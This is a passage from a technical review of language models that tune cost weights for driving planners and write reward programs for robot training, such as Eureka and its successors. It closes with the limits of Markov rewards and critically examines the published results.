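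To estimate $P$, the planner takes a prediction of where each nearby vehicle is likely to be and adds up the probabilities of all positions that would overlap with the car. It then combines the vehicles' collision probabilities as if they were independent. If one vehicle has a 3 percent chance of a collision and another has 2 percent, then $P = 1 - 0.97 \times 0.98$, or 4.9 percent, which is just under the threshold. If both have 3 percent, $P$ is 5.9 percent, and the rollout also incurs the fixed penalty.

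The language model can change $w_{\text{risk}}$ but not $w_{\text{fixed}}$, which the engineers set very high. A rollout with a collision probability above 5 percent therefore receives a very large penalty no matter how reckless the request is, but the penalty is not a hard constraint.

GPT-4o-mini doesn't write the weights directly. It gives each of the six an integer on a scale up to 10, and the software converts the integers with

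$$w_i = \hat{w}_i \, \frac{m_i}{\bar{m}}$$

$m_i$ is the integer for term $i$, $\bar{m}$ is the mean of all six integers, and $\hat{w}_i$ is the weight that the researchers tuned by hand for smooth and safe driving. Equal integers reproduce the hand-tuned weights, whether all six are 2 or all six are 9. This avoids much of the trouble caused by MPPI's sensitivity to the overall scale of a cost. It also means that the model cannot make the car more careful by raising every integer, because raising one term's weight lowers the others.

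The model also sets the reference speed as an ordinary number, so it adjusts a target as well as the weights.

### Two requests worked through

For "I'm feeling dizzy", GPT-4o-mini output the integers 5, 7, 7, 6, 5 and 5, in the order of the table below. Their mean is 5.83, so the risk weight is $100 \times 5 / 5.83 \approx 86$ and the speed weight is $2.2 \times 5 / 5.83 \approx 1.9$. For "We are very late, please be quick", it output 9, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Their mean is 4.33, so the risk weight is about 115 and the speed weight is about 4.6.

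| Term | Hand-tuned weight | Dizzy: integer and weight | Late: integer and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.2 | 5 → 1.89 | 9 → 4.57 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 7 → 0.60 | 2 → 0.23 |
| Steering rate | 0.1 | 7 → 0.12 | 3 → 0.07 |
| Steering angle | 2.0 | 6 → 2.06 | 3 → 1.38 |
| Lane | 300 | 5 → 257 | 4 → 277 |
| Collision risk | 100 | 5 → 86 | 5 → 115 |
| Reference speed | – | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |

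The risk weight is larger for the passenger in a hurry, although the model gave risk the same integer in both cases. The low integers for comfort reduced the mean, which raised the other weights. Someone who looked only at the risk weight would think the hurried passenger's car drives more carefully.

The ratio of the risk weight to the speed weight shows the opposite. It is about 45 for the dizzy passenger and 25 for the late one. At each step, the dizzy passenger's planner accepts up to 2.2 percentage points of extra collision probability to lower the speed term by one unit, while the late passenger's planner accepts up to 4.0.

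The reference speed may matter even more. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues don't give the formula for the speed term, but such terms usually square the difference between the actual and reference speeds. If this one does, speeding up from 3.5 to 3.6 metres per second reduces the term by about 2.4 units for the dizzy passenger and 15 for the late one. At the late passenger's risk weight, those 15 units would offset a rise of 13 percentage points in collision probability, so the fixed penalty at 5 percent would be the effective limit on risk.

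### How the car actually drove

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues took their traffic scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark for driving planners. They gave eight requests, in four two-message conversations, for one scenario in which the car merges into a neighbouring lane between other vehicles. They report that requests for speed led to higher average speeds and requests for comfort led to less acceleration and slower steering.

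Their measurements support the part about speed, but the effect is small. Average speeds ranged from 3.1 to 3.5 metres per second, while the reference speeds ranged from 10 to 20. The late passenger's settings had twice the reference speed and more than twice the speed weight of the dizzy passenger's, but the car drove only 0.19 metres per second faster. Every merge took between 10.0 and 10.4 seconds. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues explain that the car had to fit in with traffic that moved the same way in every run. This is reasonable, but it means the scenario leaves little room for the weights to show an effect.

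The comfort claim doesn't hold for two of the requests:

| Request | Steering rate (rad/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 0.67 | 0.25 | 3.33 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally." | 0.62 | 0.22 | 3.50 |
| "Be conservative." | 0.71 | 0.28 | 3.14 |
| "But don't be too slow." | 0.61 | 0.22 | 3.26 |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 0.85 | 0.28 | 3.52 |

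The car steered and accelerated more for the dizzy passenger than when the passenger asked for normal driving. Both runs had a reference speed of 10 metres per second, so the reference speed can't explain the difference. "Be conservative" produced as much acceleration as the most urgent request. The car did drive more slowly for the dizzy passenger, and its average steering angle was slightly smaller, at 28.0 degrees compared with 28.7.

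The differences are small, and with only one value per request and no spread over repeated runs, some may be noise from MPPI's random sampling. Two mechanical explanations are also plausible. A car with a lower speed weight may brake more often for the vehicles around it, and the acceleration measure includes braking. The comfort weights may also be too small to matter. If the terms are squared, the dizzy passenger's average acceleration and steering rate together add about 0.09 to the cost of a step, while drifting 10 centimetres from the reference path adds 2.6. Raising a comfort integer from 5 to 7 would then hardly change which rollout has the lowest cost.

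Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also use the distance travelled during the merge as a sign of smoothness, since it was shorter for cautious requests. But distance divided by average speed is about 14.8 seconds in every row of their results, so the distance is proportional to average speed and adds no separate evidence.

The results include no run with the hand-tuned weights, so they don't show whether the car drove more smoothly for the dizzy passenger than it would have without a request. The "Drive normally" request can't stand in for that run, because GPT-4o-mini responded to it by giving speed a 7 and everything else a 5, which makes the speed weight 31 percent higher than the hand-tuned one.

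### What the passenger confirms

A change takes effect only after the passenger agrees to it. GPT-4o-mini first restates the aim of the request, then lists the weights and the reference speed, and finally describes the change in plain words without mentioning weights or costs. The passenger sees only this description. If it's wrong, the passenger explains what to change, the software adds the correction to the conversation, and the model tries again. The passenger can make further requests while the car is driving. The model receives the whole conversation each time, so the passenger can ask to keep the gentler steering but speed up.

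The loop can catch a misunderstood request, but not weights that fail to produce the described motion. The dizzy passenger's description listed gentler turns and no sudden acceleration, as the passenger wanted, so there was nothing to correct. Only measurements of the drive showed that the motion didn't match the description.

The description can also mislead the passenger. In one conversation, the passenger asked the car to be "super fast" and then rejected the proposal because of heavy traffic. According to the revised description, the car would drive faster than before, with a slightly higher target speed. The reference speed was 15 metres per second in the experiment that applied the fast request directly, and 12 after the correction. "Before" presumably referred to the driving before either message, but a passenger who had just turned down a fast proposal could easily think the car would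 now go even faster than that.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note that explanations written by language models may be unreliable, and they rely on further requests during the drive to limit the harm. They illustrate the loop with four example conversations and report no trial with passengers. The weights after a correction were similar to those from applying the two requests one after the other. This suggests the model handles a conversation consistently, but it doesn't show that people would notice a bad proposal.

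### A collision on a ramp

Weights can also come from a description of the traffic situation instead of a passenger's request. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested this in a second scenario, in which the car comes down a ramp, must give way to a vehicle that won't cooperate, and then joins the main lane and speeds up. They wrote a cautious description, in which the car must put safety ahead of progress and be ready to stop, and a second one, in which the car has joined the lane safely, the path is clear and there is no immediate risk of collision.

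With weights from the cautious description, the car kept its distance but was slow to pick up speed afterwards. With weights from the other description, applied from the start of the ramp, the car hit the uncooperative vehicle. When the researchers used the cautious weights for giving way and the other set after the merge, the car handled both giving way and driving after the merge well.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues explain the collision by noting that the description said there was no risk, which led the model not to prioritize the risk term. The case is more worrying because the risk weight was still at its hand-tuned value of 100, higher than the dizzy passenger's 86. The integers for the faster description were 7, 3, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and their mean of 5 produced that risk weight. The main changes were a 40 percent higher speed weight (3.08) and a 40 percent lower acceleration penalty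 (0.3). The cautious description gave a risk weight of 150 and a speed weight of 1.24.

The risk weight therefore stayed at its normal level, and the car still crashed because the weights on other terms had changed. "Drive normally" has the same ratio of risk weight to speed weight as the settings that caused the collision, about 32, and the ratio for the late passenger's request is even lower. Neither request led to a reported collision in the other merging scenario, so the same balance between risk and speed can be acceptable in one traffic situation and dangerous in another.

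The fixed penalty also applied during the collision. It may have taken effect too late, or the planner may have mispredicted the other vehicle's path and kept its estimate of $P$ too low. The study doesn't establish which. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues suggest safety filters, among other extensions, for future work.

The description would have been accurate a few seconds later. To switch weights at the right moment, a person or a perception system must recognize that the merge is complete, and in the full design the passenger should also confirm the change. These steps are hard to fit into a merge that lasts about ten seconds unless the software prepares both sets of weights in advance.

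The integers range from 1 to 10 in the main text but from 0 to 10 in the prompt. With a minimum of 1, the risk weight can range from about 12, when risk gets a 1 and everything else a 10, to 400, when those values are reversed. If risk gets a 0, its weight is zero. A rollout with a 4 percent chance of collision at some step would then have the same risk cost as one with no chance of collision, and only the fixed penalty above 5 percent would remain. If all six integers were 0, their mean would be zero and the conversion would divide by zero. The lowest integer in the published results is 2, so neither problem occurred in the tests, but a simple check in the software could rule out both.

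### Weights chosen for the motion they produce

GPT-4o-mini chooses the weights based on descriptions of the cost terms, such as the statement that a higher acceleration penalty makes driving smoother. The prompt also contains rules of thumb, such as raising the speed weight and lowering the acceleration penalty when strong acceleration is needed. Each statement is reasonable on its own, but they don't guarantee what the car does when six terms interact in traffic.

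Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, avoid this by testing the weights first. They varied the planning parameters of the open-source driving system Apollo, simulated the resulting lane changes, grouped them by how the car behaved, and ranked the groups from gentle to forceful. This gave sets of parameters for aggressive, normal and conservative driving. The language model only chooses the style that best fits a passenger's words, using three similar examples retrieved from a collection.

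Besides weights, the parameter sets include limits on acceleration and on how sharply the car may move sideways, which Apollo's optimizer treats as bounds. Bi and colleagues report that the sets produced clearly different lane changes in simulation and that the retrieved examples helped most with indirect requests.

When engineers prepare the weight sets in advance, a passenger can have only the styles and intensities in those sets. A request to steer gently but accelerate hard doesn't fit on a scale from conservative to aggressive, though it could be met by setting the six weights separately. However, engineers can test a few prepared sets in many situations, which they can't do for every combination of six integers and a speed. The tests would have to include situations like the ramp, since a set that works for lane changes on a highway may fail elsewhere.

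*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, gives a mathematical description of a slow language model that sets the parameters of a fast controller. If the model's errors are limited in size and the controller can tolerate disturbances, the whole system should stay within bounds that grow with the size of the errors. Du and Chan call this a template for designers, not a theorem, and consider the widespread lack of stability proofs the main open problem in the field.

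### Benchmarks and real cars

Planners without a language model already do very well in ordinary traffic. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, generates 15 possible trajectories at each step, simulates them and picks the one with the best score. According to *RAD-LAD* (2026), it performs very well on nuPlan's standard scenarios and badly on two sets of unusual ones. Unlike the MPPI cost above, PDM-Closed's score multiplies the weighted sum of the driving-quality terms by safety penalties, so a violation reduces the credit for all of those terms.

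In *LLM-Assist* (2024), the planner PDM-Closed drives the car by default, and the software calls the language model only when the planner's own simulated score falls below a threshold. This approach fits the evidence that fixed weights are good enough most of the time. It would be a natural comparison for the adjustable weights of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, but they used nuPlan only as a source of scenes and didn't report benchmark scores or compare their system with another planner.

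Work on real vehicles is rarer. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small-scale racing system whose language model adjusts named MPC weights within set ranges. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four recent models tried to drive a Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a parking lot in September 2026, and only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt. These models commanded steering and speed directly, without a cost function.

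Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative test of model-set weights on a full-size car. In *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, they installed a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters in a Lexus and drove it on a test track with seven participants. The model set three weights in an MPC controller for steering (for sideways error, heading error and control effort) and three gains in a simpler controller for speed. Each response took about 1.6 seconds on the car's own computer.

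Participants gave instructions of varying directness and could take over the controls when they wanted to. With direct instructions, they took over in 5.6 percent of trips with the adjusted controller and 19.4 percent with the default one. With indirect instructions, such as remarks about wanting to enjoy the view, the rates were 8.3 and 36.1 percent, which Cui and colleagues describe as a 76.9 percent reduction. The percentages are consistent with 105 trips per controller, with 7 takeovers for the adjusted one and 24 for the default.

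That is a clear difference for a small trial, but the default controller couldn't respond to instructions. Cui and colleagues didn't tell participants which system they were using, but someone who asked for a faster ride and got no change would have had a good reason to take over. The trial therefore shows that people prefer a car that reacts to them, but it is weaker evidence that the model chose good weights. During lane changes, the estimated time to a collision with the vehicle ahead was 2.15 seconds with the adjusted controller and 2.44 seconds with the default one, both above the 1.5 seconds that Cui and colleagues treat as critical.

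The software also stored each passenger's earlier instructions and feedback and retrieved the relevant ones for each new request. In a smaller test with three participants, the takeover rate was 6.7 percent with this memory, 24.4 percent without it and 44.4 percent with default settings. Much of the reduction in takeovers thus came from what people had said about earlier drives, after feeling how the car behaved with a given set of weights.

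## Reward programs written by a language model for training

Bi and colleagues tested their driving parameters in simulation before any passenger could choose among them. Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a system from NVIDIA and three American universities, applies that idea to whole reward functions. It has GPT-4 write reward programs, trains a simulated robot on each one and keeps the programs whose robots perform best. GPT-4 can use any variable in the simulator and any formula, with no template to fill in.

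*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, puts Eureka in a separate family from systems whose code runs on the robot, because Eureka delivers only a trained policy.

### How the search works

Ma and colleagues state the problem as a search for the reward program $R$ that maximizes

$$F(\mathcal{A}(R))$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, which turns a reward program into a policy, and $F$ is the fitness function, which measures how well that policy does the task. GPT-4 never sees the code of $F$, only the scores that come out of it. One run of the search goes like this:

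1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines the robot's state variables and leaves out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, a short description of the task and some general advice, such as to return the value of each reward term separately.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 programs independently of one another. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
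3. The software trains one policy on each working program, with identical training settings, and scores every policy with the fitness function.
4. For the best program, the software compiles a log of how each term and the fitness score changed during training. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.
5. GPT-4 receives the best program and its log and writes 16 new versions. The prompt includes rules of thumb. For example, a term that hardly changed during training needs a new scale, a new formula or removal.

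Steps 3 to 5 repeat until five rounds are complete, and the whole process runs five times from scratch for each task. This produces 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 programs and up to 400 trained policies. One run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

The log matters because a fitness score doesn't show which reward term caused a bad result. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent. Revising programs also worked better than writing more of them, as two rounds of 16 programs outperformed one round of 32.

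### One program and one edit

In one of the tasks, a simulated five-fingered hand (the Shadow Hand) has to turn an object to a target orientation, then to the next target, and so on. The fitness function counts consecutive successes. The best program of the first round had a single term, which looks like this without the library prefixes and type declarations:

```python
rot_diff = abs(sum(object_rot * goal_rot) - 1) / 2
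rotation_reward = exp(-20 * rot_diff)
total_reward = rotation_reward
```

The simulator stores each orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers. When the object and target are aligned, the sum in the first line and the reward are both 1. If the object is about 52 degrees off, the sum is 0.9 and the reward drops to $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The policy trained on this program reached a fitness score of 9.29.

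According to the log, the rotation term had risen quickly to about 0.3 and then levelled off, while the number of successes kept growing. GPT-4 concluded that the term was adequate and added a penalty for fast spinning, to make the movement steadier:

```python
speed = norm(object_angvel)
penalty = exp(-10 * (speed - 5)) if speed > 5 else 0
total_reward = rotation_reward - penalty
```

The policy trained on the new version scored 10.43. But the penalty doesn't match GPT-4's description. It is largest just above the threshold of 5 radians per second and shrinks as the object spins faster, so it does almost nothing to discourage very fast spinning. The penalty is 0.90 at 5.01 radians per second, 0.007 at 5.5, and practically zero at 10.

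The first program also has a flaw that can give an object in exactly the right orientation almost no reward. Reversing the sign of all four numbers in a quaternion leaves the orientation unchanged, but in this program it changes the sum from 1 to −1 and the reward from 1 to almost 0.

These programs won their rounds despite the mistakes because the search compares behaviour and doesn't check whether the code matches its description. Luck may also explain part of the gain from 9.29 to 10.43, since training results vary from run to run, and Ma and colleagues trained one policy per candidate during the search and took the best of 16.

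### Results in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator and included running, flying and opening a cabinet. The other 20 came from a benchmark for two-handed manipulation, in which a pair of Shadow Hands throws and catches objects, opens bottles or lifts a pot. The researchers who designed the tasks had written a reward for each, and Ma and colleagues used these expert rewards as the standard for comparison.

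The abstract says that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83 percent of the tasks. The main text says it matched or beat them on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. Together that is 24 of 29, or 83 percent, so the abstract appears to count ties as wins.

The average improvement was 52 percent on a normalized scale:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

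Here "sparse" is the result of training directly on the fitness function and "human" is the result of training with the expert reward, so a score of 1 means the result equals the expert's. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few scores were extreme. One program for opening the cabinet scored 11.98, which without the limit would have raised an average over 29 tasks by about 0.3.

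The comparison with expert-written rewards favours Eureka in one way, because Eureka chose among hundreds of programs using the same measure later used in the comparison. Ma and colleagues did, however, retrain the chosen program five times before reporting its score. The comparison favours the experts in another way, because the training settings had been tuned to work well with their rewards.

Eureka could also start from an expert's reward. In a task where one hand holds a kettle and the other a bucket, the expert reward led to success in 11 percent of attempts. It gave credit for bringing the spout to the bucket only once the fingers of both hands were close to the handles. In the log, the left hand's summed finger distance mostly stayed above the 0.7 limit, so this credit hardly ever applied. After GPT-4 revised the reward in one round, the success rate was 91 percent. Ma and colleagues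 suggest that experts know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

The best-known demonstration was pen spinning, in which a simulated Shadow Hand twirls a pen between its fingers. The result depended on two phases of training as well as the reward. Ma and colleagues first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training it on the sequence of positions that makes up a spin, using the same Eureka reward in both phases. Policies trained in only one phase couldn't complete a single turn.

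### The comparison with reward templates

Ma and colleagues also built a version of Language to Rewards for these tasks, with templates and reward functions in the style of Yu and colleagues. Where possible, they made its reward terms from parts of the expert rewards, which gave it knowledge that Eureka didn't have. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. It did much worse on tasks with many joints, where it was already behind after Eureka's first round, when both methods had tried the same number of programs.

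The examples suggest why. For the running humanoid, the language model set a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and a heading, and the normalized score was 0.0, no better than training on the fitness function alone. For the kettle, its reward called for six distances to be small at once, including the distance between the kettle's handle and the bucket's handle, which has little to do with pouring, and the success rate was 7 percent. All terms counted equally, and the template could not make one depend on another, whereas the expert reward required a grip first.

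However, this test used templates in reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues designed theirs for an online planner, with weights that engineers had chosen in advance, so the results don't show how the original system would have done on these tasks.

### What the fitness function decides

With Eureka, people don't have to write the reward, but they still have to write the fitness function, which is usually easier. For the cabinet, this function checks whether the door or drawer has moved more than 0.39 units. For the humanoid, it measures progress towards a distant target. Such a measure is often a poor reward, for the same reason as the lone drawer term in Language to Rewards, but it is good enough for ranking finished policies.

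A fitness function can be wrong as well. The kettle task is described as pouring water into the bucket, but the fitness function only checks that the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. A policy that holds the kettle there without tilting it would count as a success. The 91 percent above therefore refers only to the spout's position and doesn't show how much water would have reached the bucket.

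Some goals have no obvious measure. To teach the humanoid to run naturally, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic log with plain-language comments from a person who had watched the result. The resulting gait was a little slower than the one from the standard search, but most of 20 viewers preferred it.

Eureka also requires fast simulation. The log for the Shadow Hand contains ten measurements, 300 training epochs apart, so each of the hundreds of policies trained for about 3,000 epochs. A real hand would wear out long before the search was over. Eureka is practical because Isaac Gym simulates many copies of a robot at once on graphics processors.

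### The same kind of program in an online planner

A language model can also write a reward program for a planner such as MPPI, with as much freedom as in one written for training, and the planner would start using it in its next cycle. Some systems for contact-rich manipulation do this. The code may look the same as a training reward, but nobody has trained on it, measured the outcome and discarded the failures, so the first program written is usually the one that moves the robot.

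The planner simulates many possible futures in every cycle, but it ranks them with the reward program itself, so the simulations don't correct a mistake in the program. If the program rewards the wrong motion, the planner gives that motion the best score each time. Eureka, by contrast, selects programs using a separate function that the language model didn't write.

In the search, the faulty spin penalty was harmless or even useful, as measured by the fitness score. In an online planner, the same lines would come with GPT-4's description of them as discouraging fast rotation. The planner would then penalize rotation at 5.01 radians per second but not at 10, and no trial would reveal the error.

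Some checks don't need a trial. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *TEXT2REWARD*, ran each generated program in a code interpreter and returned any error messages to the language model, which cut the share of programs with errors from 10 percent to nearly zero. An online system can run the same check, which catches crashes but not a penalty with the wrong shape. Engineers could also let the planner try the new cost in simulation before sending any commands to the motors, but a newly typed request, as in Language to Rewards, comes with no fitness function for judging the trial.

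The best reward program found by a search isn't necessarily a good cost function for a planner, because the planner's horizon is usually much shorter than a training episode.

Eureka needs hours of training for each new request, while a planner does not. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes an intermediate method, in which a language model revises a robot's program after every attempt. It concludes that search with full training runs is better when peak performance matters and that revision after one trial is better for fast adaptation. Unlike Eureka's search, this method has the robot run code that no earlier trial has tested, but the language model observes the result before the next revision.

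### Text2Reward and DrEureka

Text2Reward appeared at about the same time as Eureka and used a person instead of Eureka's automatic search. Experts described the robot and its surroundings as a small set of Python classes, and GPT-4 wrote a reward program from this description and a typed goal. Programs could have stages. For example, the reward for pushing a chair to a mark included a bonus for the robot being close to the chair only while the chair was upright, and a large penalty if the chair tilted.

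After training, a user watched a video of the policy and typed corrections. When a simulated four-legged robot lay down on its back, the user asked for it to lie the other way up, and GPT-4 changed the reward. On a difficult stacking task, fewer than three such rounds raised the success rate from 0 to almost 100 percent. Xie and colleagues report that on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the generated rewards performed about as well as expert rewards, or better.

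Xie and colleagues also moved policies trained to pick up and stack a cube from simulation to a real robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The transfer took a little calibration and some random noise during training. They consider this an advantage over model predictive control, which they say needs further parameter adjustment on a real robot.

DrEureka also extended Eureka towards real robots, by having a language model propose the ranges for domain randomization as well as the reward. Engineers often use domain randomization, which varies simulated friction, mass and motor strength at random during training, because the simulated values never match reality exactly. Choosing the ranges takes experience. If they are too narrow, the policy fails on the real machine, and if they are too wide, it trains on many situations that will never occur.

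### Searches since 2025

Researchers have since worked on three weaknesses of Eureka: it keeps little of what it has tried, it depends on being given a fitness function, and it needs many training runs.

Eureka's prompt contains only the latest best program, so a promising idea in a lower-scoring program is lost. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores every program in a tree, with its log and score, and chooses which branch to develop next with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing software. The search favours high scores but also tries branches it has rarely visited. The language model then writes a new program by changing the chosen program's structure, changing only its parameters, borrowing terms from successful programs elsewhere in the tree, reasoning about the series of edits so far, or deliberately trying something different.

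Early programs for hard tasks often all score close to zero, so their scores don't help the tree search choose between them. RF-Agent therefore also asks the language model to estimate how likely each program is to produce an expert-level policy. The estimate influences which branch the search explores next but doesn't replace the training run.

Gao and colleagues compared the methods on seven Isaac Gym tasks, with 80 programs each, and on ten two-handed tasks, with 512 programs each. The table gives the average normalized Isaac Gym scores, where 1 again means equal to the expert reward. The last column is recalculated from their results without the cabinet task.

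| Method | Language model | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka | GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task distorts the averages, as it would have in 2023 if scores had not been limited to 3. The expert reward reached only 0.11 on this task and the sparse reward 0.04. The scale divides by the difference of 0.07, so RF-Agent's result of 0.79 counts as 10.7 times the expert's. Without this task, RF-Agent's lead over Eureka is modest with GPT-4o and larger with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Better use of past attempts seems to help most when the language model's first reward programs are poor.

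The results on two-handed tasks were similar. With GPT-4o-mini, Eureka reached less than half the success rate of the expert rewards on three tasks where those rewards worked well, such as stacking blocks, while RF-Agent roughly matched them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent doesn't reduce the number of training runs needed.

*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the dependence on a fitness function. GPT-4o first makes a graph of the task, whose nodes are stages (the lamp is off, the gripper is at the switch) and whose edges are the movements between them. GPT-4o then writes reward code for the difficult stages and leaves the easy ones to ordinary motion planning. After training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro identifies what went wrong from videos of the policy, and GPT-4o revises the reward.

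On ten household tasks from RoboGen, a system that generates its own simulated tasks and rewards, the average success rate was 74.5 percent, compared with 42 percent using RoboGen's own rewards. On four tasks from the ManiSkill2 benchmark, the average was about 94 percent, and success at picking up a cube rose from 28.6 to 86.2 percent. When Yao and colleagues removed the graph, the revisions brought almost no gain on the two tasks for which they show results. Part of the improvement over RoboGen probably comes from repeated revision, since success at turning on a lamp was 57.5 percent after two rounds and 80 percent after eight.

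A model that watches videos can misjudge them. On a drawer task, performance declined late in training, and Yao and colleagues suspect that Gemini gave wrong feedback. They used the video model to guide the search but measured final success with checks in the simulator. They ran no tests on a physical robot.

In some of the newest work, the language model also writes the evaluator. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), a system based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes the simulated environment and an evaluator for the task, then freezes both before writing the reward. The reward search is a rebuilt version of Eureka that serves as a comparison for the main method. It has only two rounds of two programs, or 4 training runs, compared with 80 in one run of the original. Freezing the evaluator prevents the model from later adjusting it to suit the reward,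 but an evaluator written by the same model can still reflect the same misunderstanding of the task as the reward.

Other systems try to make better use of training runs. *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier reward programs and is compared with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 tasks from the same two benchmarks. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves reward code in three stages for robots that navigate among people. In the first stage, it gives the language model a correlation score for each candidate. All these methods depend on somebody being able to tell a good policy from a bad one. A 2026 audit of failed generated rewards, covered in the discussion of misspecified costs, shows how that judgment can go wrong.

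### Results on a real hand

Eureka's pen spinning was tested only in simulation, and results from physical hands with several fingers are still rare. In *DexSim2Real*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a four-fingered Allegro Hand mounted on an arm. They trained the policies in simulation and made 50 real attempts per task for each of three training runs. Two people who didn't know which method was in use judged the attempts.

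DrEureka succeeded in 65.1 percent of attempts on average over six tasks. Its success rate was 83.5 percent for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, 61.8 percent for turning a cube by 90 degrees with the fingertips, and 53.4 percent for flipping an object with a spatula. The older approach, domain randomization with hand-chosen ranges, succeeded in 32.1 percent of attempts on the cube. This is evidence that policies from language-model-assisted training can work on a real hand, but Zeng and colleagues describe their DrEureka baseline by how it chooses randomization ranges, so these figures don't isolate the contribution of the generated reward code.

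Their own system did better, with 78.2 percent on average and 71.2 percent on the cube, and it doesn't use a language model to write rewards. A vision-language model compares simulated images with real photographs and rates their realism, and an optimizer adjusts the simulator until the ratings improve. The hand also has touch sensors, which the policy can use. (Zeng and colleagues name a different method, Act3D, as the best competitor, at 65.1 percent, but their table gives it 66.1.)

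### Models that score camera images

Large models can also supply rewards directly, without a reward program. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to estimate from a camera image how much of a task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. This estimate is the reward, much as GPT-3's yes or no was for Kwon and colleagues. Such a model can judge things that are hard to express in code, like whether a tissue is out of its box, and it doesn't need exact positions from a simulator.

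The drawback is that there is no formula to read or correct. Each estimate also takes about 0.36 seconds, so Wu and colleagues requested one only every ten steps and reused it in between. MPPI scores hundreds of rollouts many times a second, and those rollouts are predicted states without camera images, so a model like this can't directly replace the cost function in an online planner.

In simulation, training with these scores raised an existing policy's success rate from 55.6 to 58.9 percent, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated tests. The results on two real robots were clearer. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts per task, used the scores to pick out the good ones and trained the policy further on those. Its successes out of 60 rose from 28 to 37 at opening a drawer and from 5 to 53 at pulling a tissue from its box. Using scores from the same vision-language model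 without the special training led to 57 successes with the tissue but only 11 with the drawer, fewer than before the further training.

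## What a cost function can and cannot describe

All of these methods, from adjusting six weights to writing whole programs, work only if some cost function describes the wanted behaviour. Researchers use the word expressiveness for what a kind of cost function can describe. A kind of cost function can express a behaviour if at least one function of that kind gives it a lower total cost than every alternative that doesn't count as the behaviour. The choice of functions depends on the state variables, because a formula can only use quantities that the software supplies. Even when a suitable function exists, somebody has to write it and the optimizer has to find the motion. That makes three questions:

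- Does any cost over the available state variables rank the wanted behaviour best?
- Can the language model write that cost?
- Can the optimizer find the motion that the cost favours?

### Behaviours that need a memory

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The running cost $c(x, u)$ is of this type. The result holds whether a task is described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if those policies all earn the same total and every other policy earns less.

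One of their examples is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do and the state records only the position. In another, an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. An inspection robot could meet the same problem if it passes two doors and has to photograph exactly one of them, no matter which. The state includes its position but no record of earlier photographs. Let $a$ be the extra reward for taking a photograph at the first door instead of driving past, and $b$ the same for the second door.

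| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| No photograph | 0 |
| First door only | $a$ |
| Second door only | $b$ |
| Both doors | $a + b$ |

For one photograph to score higher than none at either door, $a$ and $b$ must both be positive. But then two photographs score higher than one, so no values of $a$ and $b$ make one photograph score highest. Discounting later rewards only changes the size of $b$.

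The robot's state at the second door is the same whether or not it has already taken a photograph. If an extra variable records this, the reward can be +1 for a first photograph and −1 for another, so that one photograph scores 1 while none and two both score 0. The limit therefore applies to a reward together with a particular description of the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise describes the restrictions as applying to rewards that are Markov over the environment's own state space.

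Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for tiny environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no matching reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. In a finite environment, their algorithm can efficiently find a matching reward or determine that none exists, but a robot arm's continuous joint angles make its environment infinite. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. So if a language model writes a cost for one room, there may be no cost that suits both that room and the next. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent is able to do as well as what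 it does.

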